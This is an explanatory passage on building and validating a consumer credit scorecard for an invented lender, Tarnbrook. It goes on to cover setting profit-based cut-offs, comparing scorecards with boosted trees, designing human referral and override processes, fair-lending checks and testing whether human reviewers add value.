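The regression's *a* is 2.94, the natural logarithm of the sample's 19-to-1 odds, which gives every applicant a starting total of 587 points. Each range of each input then adds or subtracts 28.85 × *b* × *W* points. Late payments have a *b* of 0.8, so an applicant with two or more loses 28.85 × 0.8 × 1.43, or 33 points.

| Starting total 587 (invented) | Weakest range | Middle range | Strongest range |
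|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | Two or more: −33 | One: −13 | None: +11 |
| Age of credit file | Under 2 years: −16 | 2 to 7 years: +1 | Over 7 years: +8 |
| Time in current job | Under 1 year: −11 | 1 to 5 years: −1 | Over 5 years: +8 |
| Share of card limits in use | Over 70%: −27 | 30% to 70%: −4 | Under 30%: +14 |

The bakery worker loses 33 points for her late payments and 16 for her short file. She gains 8 for her years in the job and 14 because she uses little of her card limit, so her new score is 560. That corresponds to repayment odds of 7.5 to 1, or an 11.8 percent chance of default. If her wages had arrived on time and her record had been clean, she would have scored 604, with an estimated 2.8 percent chance of default.

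She scored 588 on the old card, but the two scores can't be compared directly because each lender picks its own scale. *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) gives a formula for converting the scores on an instalment-loan card into probabilities. On that card, a 10 percent chance of default corresponds to a score of about 360, compared with about 565 on Tarnbrook's new scale.

### Setting the cut-off from profit

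That figure of 10 percent comes out of the lender's accounts. Let *G* be the gain on a loan that the customer repays, *L* the loss on one that defaults, and *p* the probability of default. The expected profit on the loan is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

A loan has a positive expected profit when the probability of default, *p*, is below *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain if the borrower repays and *L* is the loss if the borrower defaults. On a $6,000 loan over three years, Tarnbrook earns $600 if the borrower repays and loses $5,400 if the borrower defaults. The limit is therefore 600 ÷ (600 + 5,400), or 10 percent, which means odds of 9 to 1 in favor of repayment. The cut-off score is 501.9 + 28.85 × ln(9), or about 565.

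| Score (invented) | Odds of repaying | Probability of default | Expected profit on a $6,000 loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 545 | 4.5 to 1 | 18.3% | −$499 |
| 565 | 8.9 to 1 | 10.1% | −$5 |
| 585 | 17.8 to 1 | 5.3% | $282 |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% | $406 |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% | $502 |

Tarnbrook sets its new cut-off at 565 and keeps a referral band of 20 points on either side, from 545 to 584, so the bakery worker's application, which scored 560, still goes to a loan officer.

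The position of the cut-off can be judged only by the loans nearest to it. A common mistake is to judge it by the average loan. If 4 percent of the borrowers Tarnbrook approves default, a manager may compare that figure with the 10 percent limit and conclude that there is room to lower the cut-off. But lowering it would add only applicants who score under 565, every one of whom has more than a 10 percent chance of default.

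The answer is only as accurate as the values used for *G* and *L*, and both change. The loan in the earlier illustration, with its limit of one in eight, would need a score of only 558, so a single cut-off for all loan sizes is a compromise. Recoveries and the cost of the money Tarnbrook borrows to lend also change.

The largest danger is that the odds at each score will change. If a recession halved the odds at every score, an applicant with 565 points would have odds of 4.5 to 1, and the break-even score would rise 20 points to 585. Lenders who fear this often set the cut-off above the break-even point and accept a smaller profit in good years. This also harms refused applicants, since by the lender's own estimate some of them would have been good customers. The formula can be used to calculate the expected profit lost, but not to decide whether the lender should make that trade. At Tarnbrook,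 each applicant refused just below a cut-off of 585 costs about $280 in expected profit if the recession never comes.

### Checking the score

The analysts now score the 6,000 later loans they set aside. These are a harder test than a random slice of the original sample, because the borrowers applied in somewhat different conditions, as the next applicants will. The three standard measures assess different qualities of a score, so it can do well on one and badly on another.

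Five borrowers are enough to show the first two. Their scores and outcomes are 620 (repaid), 605 (repaid), 590 (defaulted), 575 (repaid) and 550 (defaulted).

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score ranks borrowers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good borrower has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Three good borrowers and two defaulters make six pairs. The score ranks five of them correctly, but the defaulter at 590 outranks the good borrower at 575, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Some lenders quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is twice the AUC minus 1.

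The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers who score at or below the same point. At 550 the gap is 50 points (50 percent minus 0), at 575 it is 17 (50 minus 33), and at 590 it is 67 (100 minus 33). The gap at 590 is the largest, so the statistic is 0.67. That score is not necessarily the best cut-off, because the calculation treats a lost customer and a default as equally serious, while at Tarnbrook a default costs nine times as much.

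Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so adding 50 points to every score would leave them unchanged but make the cut-off wrong. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed default rates, catches that kind of error. If 1,000 of the test loans had an average predicted default rate of 8 percent, Tarnbrook should see about 80 defaults among them. If it sees 120, the true odds of repayment are 7.3 to 1 instead of the 11.5 to 1 the card implied, and the scores are about 13 points too high. If the same error runs through the whole scale, the real break-even score is 578, and Tarnbrook has been losing money, on average, on the loans it approved between 565 and 578.

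Ordinary modelling choices can cause such errors. Because defaults are rare, analysts sometimes weight them so that in total they count as much as the good loans. With Tarnbrook's odds of 19 to 1, an applicant whose true risk is 5 percent would then get a forecast of about 50 percent. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, show the effect on survey data from 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Their model predicted who had a bank account, which was true of 14 percent, so the study illustrates the method but is not evidence about lending. Passing the weighted model's forecasts through a small correcting regression cut their average squared error from 0.158 to 0.088 and left the AUC unchanged at 0.854.

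The repair takes little work. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes a version in which the analyst fits a new logistic regression with a single input, the old model's log odds. The new regression shifts and stretches the scale without changing the ranking, but it needs recent outcomes, which arrive two years late.

A lender can get an earlier warning by checking whether its applicants have changed. If the share with two or more late payments has risen from 7 percent to 12 percent since the scorecard was built, the lender is applying it to a different population. Population stability tests compare the distribution of scores or inputs then and now, and *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) surveys them. A shift doesn't prove that the forecasts are wrong, since the scorecard may still rank the new applicants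 well, but it is a reason to look at first missed payments without waiting for full defaults.

With defaults this rare, a model can also have a good AUC and still be poor at finding them. Poretschkin and Naeven therefore report average precision too, which measures what share of the people a model marks as risky actually default. They let software choose the ranges and inputs for one card and built the other by hand. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.852 and 0.850, and average precision was 0.374 for the automated card and 0.360 for the handmade one. Both precision figures are far above the 0.067 that random marking would give at this default rate.

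### Scorecards against boosted trees and hybrids

A scorecard adds up separate effects, so it misses the kind of combination that gave Liu's model its advantage. Using 80 percent of a card limit may indicate little extra risk for someone with 15 clean years on file but much more for someone whose file is 14 months old. Gradient-boosted trees can capture this difference. A decision tree sorts borrowers through a series of yes-or-no questions, and boosting builds hundreds of small trees in turn, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. XGBoost and CatBoost are two widely used versions.

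Hybrid models are designed to keep the scorecard. Kanziga and colleagues first fit a logistic regression on weights of evidence, then train boosted trees to predict its errors. They add a share of the predicted error to the scorecard's forecast, and that share is largest where the scorecard is least certain.

A newer method, TabPFN-3, doesn't have to be fitted by the lender. It is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. The lender gives it a table of past loans and their outcomes, along with the new applicants, and it returns forecasts. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 credit-default datasets. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, and CatBoost was the best of the established methods at 0.750.

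The table gives AUCs, so each 0.01 means one more pair in a hundred in the right order.

| Test | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liashkov and colleagues: 19 datasets, random split | 0.725 | 0.785 | not tested |
| Liashkov and colleagues: same datasets, outcomes arriving late | 0.717 | 0.753 | not tested |
| Kanziga and colleagues: 30,000 Taiwanese card accounts | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776 (hybrid) |
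| Baesens and colleagues: 6 datasets with 15% defaults | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 (TabPFN-3) |

Across all 19 datasets, the trees beat logistic regression by four to six pairs in a hundred, but the first two rows overstate their lead for a consumer lender. Four of the datasets are about company bankruptcies, with dozens of accounting ratios as inputs, and the trees win by far more on those (0.952 against 0.674 on one Polish set). Without those four, the trees' average lead shrinks from 0.060 to 0.026 on the random split, and from 0.036 to about 0.005 when outcomes arrive late, as they do in real lending. On a set of vehicle loans, logistic regression was well ahead, by 0.708 to 0.633.

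The logistic regression in those rows isn't a proper scorecard either, because Liashkov and colleagues didn't group the numbers they gave it. The effect is clearest on the records that Poretschkin and Naeven used, which are also among the 19 datasets. On them, raw logistic regression reached 0.703, boosted trees 0.857 and the two scorecards 0.85. The tests used different slices of the data, so the comparison is rough, but grouping seems to have recovered nearly everything that the regression had missed on these records. It doesn't always do so, because Kanziga and colleagues used weights of evidence on the Taiwanese card data and their scorecard still trailed the trees by 0.056.

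The amount of data also matters. Liashkov and colleagues found logistic regression slightly ahead with fewer than 300 known outcomes, and the tree models clearly ahead with thousands. Baesens and colleagues removed defaults from their data until only one borrower in 400 defaulted, and CatBoost then fell just behind logistic regression, at 0.683 against 0.689. TabPFN-3 did best, at 0.718. A lender with a new product and a few dozen defaults may gain more from a model like TabPFN-3 than a large bank would.

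However, better ranking came with worse calibration. TabPFN-3 forecast too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. CatBoost forecast too many, by 1.3 points, while logistic regression was within a tenth of a point. If TabPFN-3's gap held at Tarnbrook's cut-off, applicants with a forecast of 10 percent would default 11.4 percent of the time, and the lender would lose an average of about $85 on each of those loans. A lender that checks for this error can correct it with the single-input regression.

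In exchange, the lender gives up the ability to read the model. Anyone can recompute a scorecard total by hand, and two late payments lower it by 33 points for every applicant. In a boosted-tree model, the effect of two late payments depends on everything else in the file, so no table of points exists. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proposes a partial substitute. It compares an applicant's odds of default with and without knowledge of one fact, given the rest of her record, to produce a weight of evidence that applies only to her. This helps a lender who has to give her reasons for a refusal, but not a manager who wants to know in advance how the model treats late payers in general.

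Lenders can at least rule out absurd forecasts, because the software for boosted trees lets an analyst require that predicted risk never fall as debts rise and never rise as income rises. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) fitted the same models with and without such rules on five public datasets. The rules lowered the AUC by 0 to 2.9 percent, and by less than 0.2 percent in most tests on the two largest datasets. The loss was largest for Polish bankruptcy data with rules on 41 of 64 inputs, where the squared error of the forecasts also grew by about 13 percent. Consumer lenders with large portfolios therefore lose almost no predictive power by adding such rules. The rules fix only the direction of each effect, and its size still varies from one applicant to the next.

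The hybrid is less clear than it first looks. Kanziga and colleagues calculated how much of each forecast came from the scorecard and how much from the correction. Only 6 percent of the Taiwanese borrowers had a forecast that rested almost wholly on the scorecard, and 69.5 percent of those people defaulted, so a lender would have refused nearly all of them anyway. For 65 percent of borrowers, the correction supplied more than 30 percent of the total. Their average default rate was 12.5 percent, close to where a cut-off like Tarnbrook's would fall. The opaque part of the model therefore has the most influence on forecasts for the applicants who are hardest to decide on. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that part of this pattern comes from the measure, since any correction looks small beside a large scorecard forecast.

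For a lender of Tarnbrook's size, a careful scorecard is a sensible default, and a boosted-tree model with direction rules is a useful comparison. The analysts can run both on the 6,000 later loans and calculate the difference in dollars at the cut-off. If the trees add only a few thousand dollars a year, the scorecard is the better choice because it is easier to read. If they add much more, the analysts should first find out which combination of facts is missing from the scorecard, because they can often add it as a separate input.

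### Adding bank-account data

Adding new data to a simple model may improve its predictions more than using a new model on the old data. A credit file records debts, usually month by month, while a bank account shows wages and bill payments day by day. In many countries, applicants can now let lenders see their bank account data.

The closest published test of daily detail is *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), which fed the full curve of each borrower's daily credit use into a logistic regression. This model's AUC was 0.900, against 0.890 for a standard logistic regression and 0.894 for XGBoost. Only the lead over the standard regression was statistically significant. When the model used just the month-end values from each curve, its AUC fell to 0.892 and that lead was no longer significant. The improvement therefore came from what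 happened between month-ends, and a simple model was enough to pick it up. The test covered credit behaviour, and the flow of wages and rent through a current account may be more or less informative.

Large banks are going further. Baesens and colleagues cite PRAGMA, a model that the online bank Revolut trained on its own customers' transactions and account histories. They take its reported gains as a sign that private data will matter more as good modelling tools become widely available. Lenders can't buy these histories from a credit bureau, so the bank where an applicant already keeps her money has an advantage.

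Where few people have accounts at financial institutions, lenders score them on other records. Fewer than half of adults in Tanzania, Rwanda and Uganda have such an account, and Kanziga and colleagues describe digital lenders there that use mobile-money transfers, phone records and earlier tiny loans. Kanziga and colleagues also cite research in Latin America which found that calling patterns predicted whether people repaid small loans.

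Account data would help the bakery worker in two ways. Her bank account may be much older than her credit file, and it would show the late wages that the loan officer learned about by telephone. Tarnbrook could turn that information into a standard input, such as the number of late payments in months when wages arrived on time, and assign it points like any other input.

The old precautions matter even more for the new inputs. The analysts must cut off each account history at the application date, since even a week of later transactions could reveal the outcome. They need a separate range for people who refuse access or are paid in cash, and they must track what those people lose as a result. Account data also lose their predictive value quickly once many applicants learn to raise their balances, for example by borrowing from a friend for a month. Payments can also reveal a person's religion,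 health or family situation, which a credit file leaves out, so a lender that adds every transaction category the software selects may bring back facts it had deliberately kept off the scorecard.

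## Sending applications to a human reviewer and recording overrides

Tarnbrook's new scorecard ranks every applicant, but the lender still has to decide which applications its system may settle alone. Like many lenders, it uses fixed policy rules and score bands to divide applications into three groups: approve, refuse and refer.

A policy rule is an if-then instruction that applies whatever the score. Some rules require the lender to refuse an application outright, for instance when the applicant is too young to sign a contract. Others send it to a reviewer because a person may be able to resolve the problem. Sometimes the law limits the choice. The FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, notes in its handbook for examiners, *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), that a lender may not refuse credit merely because a credit file carries a fraud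 alert and must instead verify the applicant's identity.

Lenders use score bands to sort the applicants whom no rule has stopped. Skanderson and Ritter (2014), in *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards*, describe some card issuers that automate nearly every decision and others that automate only the top and bottom of the score range and leave the middle to staff. Tarnbrook refuses applicants below 545 and approves those at 585 or above. It refers everyone in between to a reviewer because they are so close to break-even that one new fact can easily change the right decision.

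The band of scores sent for review may still be too narrow. The bakery worker's late payments lowered her score by 44 points. The same payroll mix-up could have lowered a colleague's score from 574 to 530, and the system would have refused that person without anyone making a phone call. A band wide enough to include such cases would also include many applicants who have nothing unusual to explain. Tarnbrook keeps the narrower band and lets refused applicants ask for a second look.

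In mortgage lending, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter marks a doubtful loan "refer with caution", and Freddie Mac's system marks it "caution". A human underwriter can then check the whole file against the written guidelines, which lenders call manual underwriting. The economist Stanley Longhofer describes this sorting of applications as Yes, No and Maybe in the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of statements by lenders, researchers and advocates.

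Longhofer distinguishes two kinds of applications that are neither clear approvals nor clear denials. Marginal applications contain ordinary facts that nearly add up to an approval. Irregular ones contain something too rare for a model to have learned, such as late payments during an illness. Without a score, an underwriter has to judge both kinds. With one, the lender can use the score to weigh the marginal applications, often approving them, which leaves the underwriter more time for the irregular ones, where she may find information that the system lacks.

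Longhofer also argues that when a person settles a Maybe, it isn't an override, because the system never made a decision. That is a fair description of mortgages, but a lender that doesn't call these decisions overrides may not count them either.

### What reviewers do with yellow cases

German banks commonly use a traffic-light version of the same division. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin institute HIIG, draws on interviews with people who work with such systems. Green means approval and red means rejection. A yellow case goes to a risk analyst, who reviews the applicant's finances and makes the final decision. Front-desk staff take the application, help the customer avoid input errors and pass on unclear cases. They can see the score but have no say when the signal is green or red.

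René Stephan, who advises business customers, told the researchers about parents on parental leave. He would never have expected his bank to offer them a mortgage, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. A rule that looks only at current income can't distinguish a temporary drop from a lasting one. Tarnbrook's officer did similar work when she telephoned the bakery worker. The interviews give a good picture of what review involves, but not of how often analysts change a result or whether borrowers repay the resulting loans.

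Some employees did not know whether their bank's system used if-then rules or AI, or what its limits were. The researchers warn that such staff may accept its recommendations uncritically or distrust them too much. They also found that nobody had a complete view of the process, which makes special cases harder to correct.

### Three arrangements for sign-off

Suppose Tarnbrook receives 10,000 applications in a year (all figures in this example are invented). The system approves 6,000, refuses 2,500 and refers 1,500. Of the referred applicants, 600 score from 545 to 564, 700 score from 565 to 584, and 200 score higher but triggered a policy rule. A proper review takes 20 minutes, and a reviewer costs $40 an hour.

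Tarnbrook could have a person sign every decision, only the referred ones, or only those that refused applicants appeal. If a person signed only the appealed decisions, there would be no referral band. The system would refuse everyone who scored below 565 or triggered a rule, 3,300 people in all, and one in ten of them would appeal.

| Who gets a human review (invented) | Files reviewed | Hours a year | Cost |
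|---|---|---|---|
| Every applicant | 10,000 | 3,333 | $133,000 |
| Referred applicants | 1,500 | 500 | $20,000 |
| Refused applicants who appeal | 330 | 110 | $4,400 |

Reviewing everyone costs $113,000 more than reviewing only referrals, and all of the extra money is spent on 8,500 applicants whose scores are well away from the cut-off. A default costs Tarnbrook $5,400, so to pay for themselves the extra reviews would have to prevent 21 defaults a year or keep 189 good customers from being refused. If reviewers wrongly refused nine good customers, the loss would cancel the saving from one prevented default.

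A lender that wants a reviewer to sign every decision but won't pay for careful review of every file has to spend less time on each. A reviewer who signs 300 files in a 7.5-hour day has 90 seconds per file. At that speed, signing all 10,000 takes 250 hours, half of what Tarnbrook spends on careful review of the referrals alone. This is cheaper and looks stricter, but 90 seconds is too short to call the bakery worker's employer. Whether such a signature would count as a human decision in law is a separate question.

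Reviewing only referrals lets reviewers spend their time where they can change the most decisions. However, they can miss serious errors in files that fall outside the score band for referral. If a credit bureau has mixed up two people's debts, an applicant may score 480, too low for referral, and never reach a reviewer.

Appeals can catch that error only if the applicant discovers it and complains. Nobody appeals an approval, so reviewers who saw only appeals would never see the bad loans that the system approves. Some refused applicants' complaints also get more attention than others'. In the San Francisco Fed's collection, Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, an advocacy coalition, recalls a 1996 report that Lawrence Lindsey, then a Federal Reserve governor, had been refused a Toys "R" Us credit card because too many lenders had checked his file. The trade press predicted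 that lenders would now look harder at such refusals. Stein wonders whether refusing low-income or immigrant applicants had ever prompted similar reflection.

For a lender of Tarnbrook's size, the best choice is probably to both review referrals and hear appeals. If one in ten refused applicants still appealed, the two together would take about 600 hours a year.

### Recording overrides and limiting them

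*Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's guidance for examiners of national banks, sorts overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special rule the lender has made for certain applications. An informational override rests on a fact the score leaves out, such as large deposits at the same bank, and may point to a gap in the scorecard. An intuitive override rests on "gut feeling". Nobody can check a gut feeling afterwards, so Tarnbrook doesn't accept one as a reason.

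For every file a person reviews, Tarnbrook stores the score, the recommended decision, the final decision, the officer's name and how long the review took. If the officer overrides the score, she picks a reason code from a short list and attaches the evidence. The bakery worker's code is "late payments caused by employer", with the payroll letter attached. A code such as "good customer" would be useless because it could justify almost anything.

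The code has to stay on the loan until the borrower repays or defaults, so that Tarnbrook can learn which reasons were good ones. Some lenders drop a code once the condition behind it no longer applies, and the FDIC tells examiners to check whether this spoils the comparison with ordinary loans. Codes can also improve the next scorecard. If "late payments caused by employer" turns up forty times in a year, the analysts should add a field for it. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage writes in the San Francisco Fed's collection that a high rate of overrides may mean that the score omits an important risk factor and that the lender should rebuild it.

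The two standard rates are

low-side rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ applicants below the cut-off

high-side rate = refusals above the cut-off ÷ applicants above the cut-off

A referral band makes the formulas ambiguous. Suppose Tarnbrook's reviewers approve 150 of the 600 referred applicants who scored below 565. They refuse 120 of the 700 in the upper half of the band and 60 of the 200 who triggered a rule.

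| How Tarnbrook counts (invented) | Low-side rate | High-side rate |
|---|---|---|
| Around the cut-off of 565 | 150 of 3,100 (4.8%) | 180 of 6,900 (2.6%) |
| Leaving out everyone in the band | 0 of 2,500 (0%) | 60 of 6,200 (1.0%) |
| Around the top of the band, 585 | 730 of 3,800 (19.2%) | 60 of 6,200 (1.0%) |

Some banks in the 1990s left the band out of their override counts. By that method Tarnbrook has no low-side overrides, because the system refuses everyone below 545 before a reviewer sees the file. The OCC considered it inappropriate to leave the band out and recommended counting around its top, which treats every approval in the band as an override. That count is a good measure of how much of Tarnbrook's lending depends on judgement. Counting around the cut-off is better for finding decisions that went against the score, as long as the lender includes the band.

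Overrides need a limit because approving low scorers without real information loses money on average. An applicant who scores 555 has a 13.7 percent chance of default, and Tarnbrook loses an average of $222 on a $6,000 loan to such a person. If its 150 low-side overrides had an average score of 555 and were based only on goodwill, they would cost about $33,000.

Frequent overrides also distort later tests of the score. Officers hand-pick the low scorers who get loans, and if they choose well, these borrowers' repayment records make low scores look safer than they are. The FDIC (2024) considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cut-off, but accepts that the rate may rise temporarily when a lender changes systems, as Tarnbrook is doing.

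Regulators have never settled on a maximum override rate. The OCC advised banks to set their own. A contributor to BankersOnline, a trade website, repeated a rumour that OCC examiners became suspicious above 10 percent, but warned that the figure wasn't in the examination procedures. A 10 percent limit also means little until the lender specifies what it is a percentage of. Tarnbrook would pass easily if it counted overrides relative to its cut-off, but fail badly if it counted them relative to the top of the band.

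If officers at Tarnbrook approve more than 6 percent of applicants below the cut-off, a manager has to find out why. A strict quota would be worse, because officers who had used it up by November would have to refuse deserving applicants in December.

American banks now have more freedom in how they handle referrals and overrides. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance and announced a replacement, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, that sets no enforceable standards. The replacement also excludes simple if-then rules, including many of the policy rules that send applications to a person. Lenders must still follow anti-discrimination laws when they grant or deny an override.

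### How loose overrides lead to unequal treatment

Overrides let officers give applicants the benefit of the doubt, and officers may not do so evenly. In the San Francisco Fed's collection, the urban-planning scholar Dan Immergluck cites the case of Deposit Guaranty, a lender that favoured non-minority applicants in its override process.

Differences in approval rates between groups often begin before anyone makes a decision. Of the 600 Tarnbrook applicants who scored between 545 and 564, suppose 400 are white and 200 are Black. Officers approve 120 of the white applicants (30 percent) and 30 of the Black applicants (15 percent). The gap comes from who got a phone call. Officers called 70 percent of the white applicants and 35 percent of the Black applicants, and approved 43 percent of the people they called in each group. Each approval has a sound reason and a supporting document, so a manager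 who checked only the approved files would find nothing wrong. If officers had also called 70 percent of the Black applicants, they would have approved about 30 more of them.

Stein describes unequal help of this kind in tests by fair housing councils in California, in which bank and thrift staff were less likely to give customers of colour a loan application or information that could strengthen one. The OCC also warned that staff can introduce unequal treatment before scoring by describing one applicant's credit problems more kindly than another's when they enter the data.

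A lender can look for these differences in three ways. The first is to compare officers, which works best if a computer assigns the files at random, as it did at Liu's Chinese lender. Tarnbrook's reviewers changed 330 of the 1,500 recommendations, or 22 percent. With three officers handling 500 files each, chance alone would usually give each officer 90 to 130 changes. If one officer made 35 changes and another made 185, they are applying different standards, even though the overall rate looks normal.

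A review of overrides can compare branches, and should include any brokers or sister companies that handle applications. Immergluck points out that a lender may report few overrides because its brokers make the discretionary decisions before the lender receives the files.

Override records can also help check whether a lender treats protected groups differently at similar scores. The OCC told its examiners to compare applicants a bank had approved through overrides with refused applicants from a protected group who had about the same scores, and to ask whether the refused applicants were any less qualified. This is harder for loans other than mortgages, because mortgage lenders record race and sex, while Skanderson and Ritter note that analysts of other loans have to infer them from names and addresses.

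A second review gives the lender a chance to correct a decision before the applicant hears of it. Stein recommends written guidelines, a reason on every file and a small number of senior staff with the power to override. Concentrating that power makes decisions more consistent, but it also lets any prejudice those few people have affect the whole loan book, so somebody else has to check their decisions. Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank describes a committee that met every week to re-examine all mortgage refusals of minority applicants. A lender that copied this would do better to include comparable refusals of white applicants, because applicants benefit from the extra review and because the lender can't tell whether it treats two groups differently by looking at only one.

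None of this makes it safer to abolish review. Longhofer argues that minority and lower-income applicants are more likely to have irregular files, so they would lose most if lenders refused every Maybe. Collins, Harvey and Nigro, in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, find some support for this in 2,266 applications for home-improvement loans that one bank received in 1996. The bank's refusal rate was 23.5 percentage points higher for lower-income applicants than for higher-income ones. If the bank had strictly followed its own custom score, with a cut-off that produced the same total number of refusals, the gap would have exceeded 30 points.

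However, the gap would have been only 11.4 points under a strict bureau-score cut-off, and the bank had used both scores as well as judgement, so its reviewers were not solely responsible for the improvement on the custom score. The economists also had no repayment records, so they could not tell which gap best reflected real differences in risk.

### Signs of an empty signature and of selective discretion

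Human review can fail because reviewers accept whatever the system recommends, or because they use their discretion for only some applicants. Records of overrides can reveal both problems.

| What Tarnbrook records | Possible sign of an empty signature | Possible sign of selective discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each file | A minute or two, whatever the file contains | Much longer for some groups at the same score |
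| Calls and requests for documents | Almost none | Common for some applicants, rare for similar ones |
| Changed recommendations | Close to zero for months | Concentrated in one officer, branch or group |
| Written reasons | The same copied sentence | Vague reasons that only some applicants receive |

No single sign is conclusive. A low rate of changes may mean the scorecard has improved, and long reviews may reflect complicated files. But lenders tend to worry about too many overrides and overlook the possibility that there are too few. The FDIC lists high volumes of exceptions to lending policy as a warning sign, but also extremely low volumes, because a policy without exceptions may be too vague to limit anything.

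Deloitte's *AI workforce transformation* uses an invented case to show how the first problem can develop unnoticed. Over eighteen months, a bank's override rate on personal loans falls sharply while its model's accuracy holds steady, and no alarm goes off. A later review finds that the analysts had gradually stopped judging the difficult cases for themselves. Tarnbrook could catch this by setting an alarm for low override rates as well as high ones, and by occasionally slipping in a file with a known error, such as a payslip that contradicts the application form.

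Reviewers may also have good reasons to agree with the model. Longhofer notes that investigating a file takes effort, and that the companies that buy mortgages may not want loans that a scoring model first rejected. If a reviewer has to write a paragraph to disagree but needs only one click to agree, she will tend to agree. Tarnbrook therefore asks for a short reason in both cases.

### When AI drafts the memo

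In 2026, reviewers increasingly start from machine-written text, such as a loan memo that summarises an application and recommends a decision. These memos matter most in business lending, where loans are larger and less standard. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks now let AI score borrowers and draft these memos, often without updating their own rules. Bank Director's *What every bank should know about AI in lending* also describes tools that draft underwriting narratives and suggest how to structure a loan.

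Lugo (2026), in *Banks are using AI to review loans*, reports that some banks use AI to refresh credit scores, update property values and compare the terms in loan documents, while people still decide how much money to set aside for bad loans. Separating preparation from judgement is harder when AI writes a memo, because choosing which facts to summarise is already part of the judgement. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders increasingly worry that staff will stop noticing mistakes when AI is right most of the time. The regulators' new guidance doesn't yet help with these problems because it excludes generative and agentic AI, though the agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use them.

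If drafted memos cut Tarnbrook's reviews from 20 minutes to 8, its referrals would take 200 hours a year instead of 500. Whether that is a real saving depends on what work the officer skips. A memo written from the bakery worker's file would accurately report two late payments and a credit history of only 14 months, and would make a persuasive case for refusal, but it would omit the payroll problem, which wasn't in the file. Tarnbrook can use the drafts without losing the telephone call by having the officer call the applicant and note her own view before she opens the memo. It should also keep the draft with her final version so that a manager can see what she changed.

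## Testing whether the human reviewer improves the decision

Tarnbrook's override records show what its reviewers changed, but not whether the changes improved the lender's decisions. Suppose 129 of the 150 applicants whom officers approved below the cut-off repaid their loans (an invented figure, like all of Tarnbrook's). This wouldn't show good judgement, because applicants who score around 555 have a 13.7 percent chance of default, so about 129 of 150 picked at random would also have repaid. To break even on these loans, the officers have to keep defaults to 15. But the number of defaults varies by about four in either direction by chance, so 15 or 16 defaults in one year wouldn't prove much either. Tarnbrook has no outcomes for the applicants whom officers refused above the cut-off.

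A reviewer is worth paying for only if the lender does better with her than it would without her. Testing this requires a baseline for how the lender would have done without her, and there are three common ways to get one.

### Three ways to test a reviewer

Random assignment is the most reliable test. Each time an applicant scores from 545 to 584, Tarnbrook's software could choose at random, with equal odds, whether to send the file to a reviewer or let the cut-off decide. The two groups would otherwise differ only by chance, so a large and lasting difference in results must come from the review. Tarnbrook has 1,300 such applicants a year, excluding those who trigger a policy rule.

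| One year of the test (invented) | The cut-off decides | A reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 650 | 650 |
| Loans of $6,000 | 350 | 365 |
| Defaults | 26 | 21 |
| Profit on the loans | $54,000 | $93,000 |
| Cost of the reviews | $0 | $8,700 |

The reviewers' decisions are worth about $30,000 more than the cut-off's. But the gap in defaults typically varies by six or seven through chance, and each default that turns into a good loan is worth $6,000, so chance could produce a gap of $40,000 even if the reviewers added nothing. Tarnbrook would need about four years of applications to be reasonably sure whether the reviewers help, and then another two years for the last loans to finish. Letting the cut-off decide only a tenth of the files would affect fewer applicants, but the test would take about three times as long.

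This test does not require guessing how refused applicants would have repaid, because a refused application earns nothing in either group. But it does not show which refusals were mistakes, or how reviewers would do with scores outside the band. Tarnbrook also has to count every applicant in the group the coin put her in. If the cut-off refuses someone who then gets a loan on appeal, that loan belongs to the cut-off group. The test also puts some applicants at a disadvantage. If the bakery worker had drawn tails, nobody would have telephoned her employer unless she appealed.

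A lender whose officers decide every application has no unreviewed decisions to compare with theirs. It can instead estimate what each loan would have earned on the terms the model recommended, and compare that with what the loan did earn. This requires only stored recommendations, not an experiment, and yields a figure for every loan, which the lender can sort by officer, time of day or reason for the change. The weakness is that the lender must estimate the result of a loan it never made. Suppose the model recommends $3,000 and the officer approves $6,000, and the borrower can't manage the larger payments and defaults, costing the lender $5,400. If the analyst assumes that she would also have defaulted on the smaller loan, at a cost of $2,700, the officer's mistake appears to cost $2,700. If she would in fact have repaid the smaller loan, at a profit of $300, the mistake cost $5,700.

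The third method compares strict officers with lenient ones, and it works only if a computer assigns the files at random. Say a strict officer approves 250 of her 500 files and 17 of those borrowers default, while a lenient colleague approves 300 of his 500 and 24 default. His 50 extra loans led to 7 extra defaults. That rate of 14 percent is above Tarnbrook's 10 percent limit and means a loss of about $12,000. The method is useful because it isolates the doubtful cases, the people whom one officer would approve and another would refuse.

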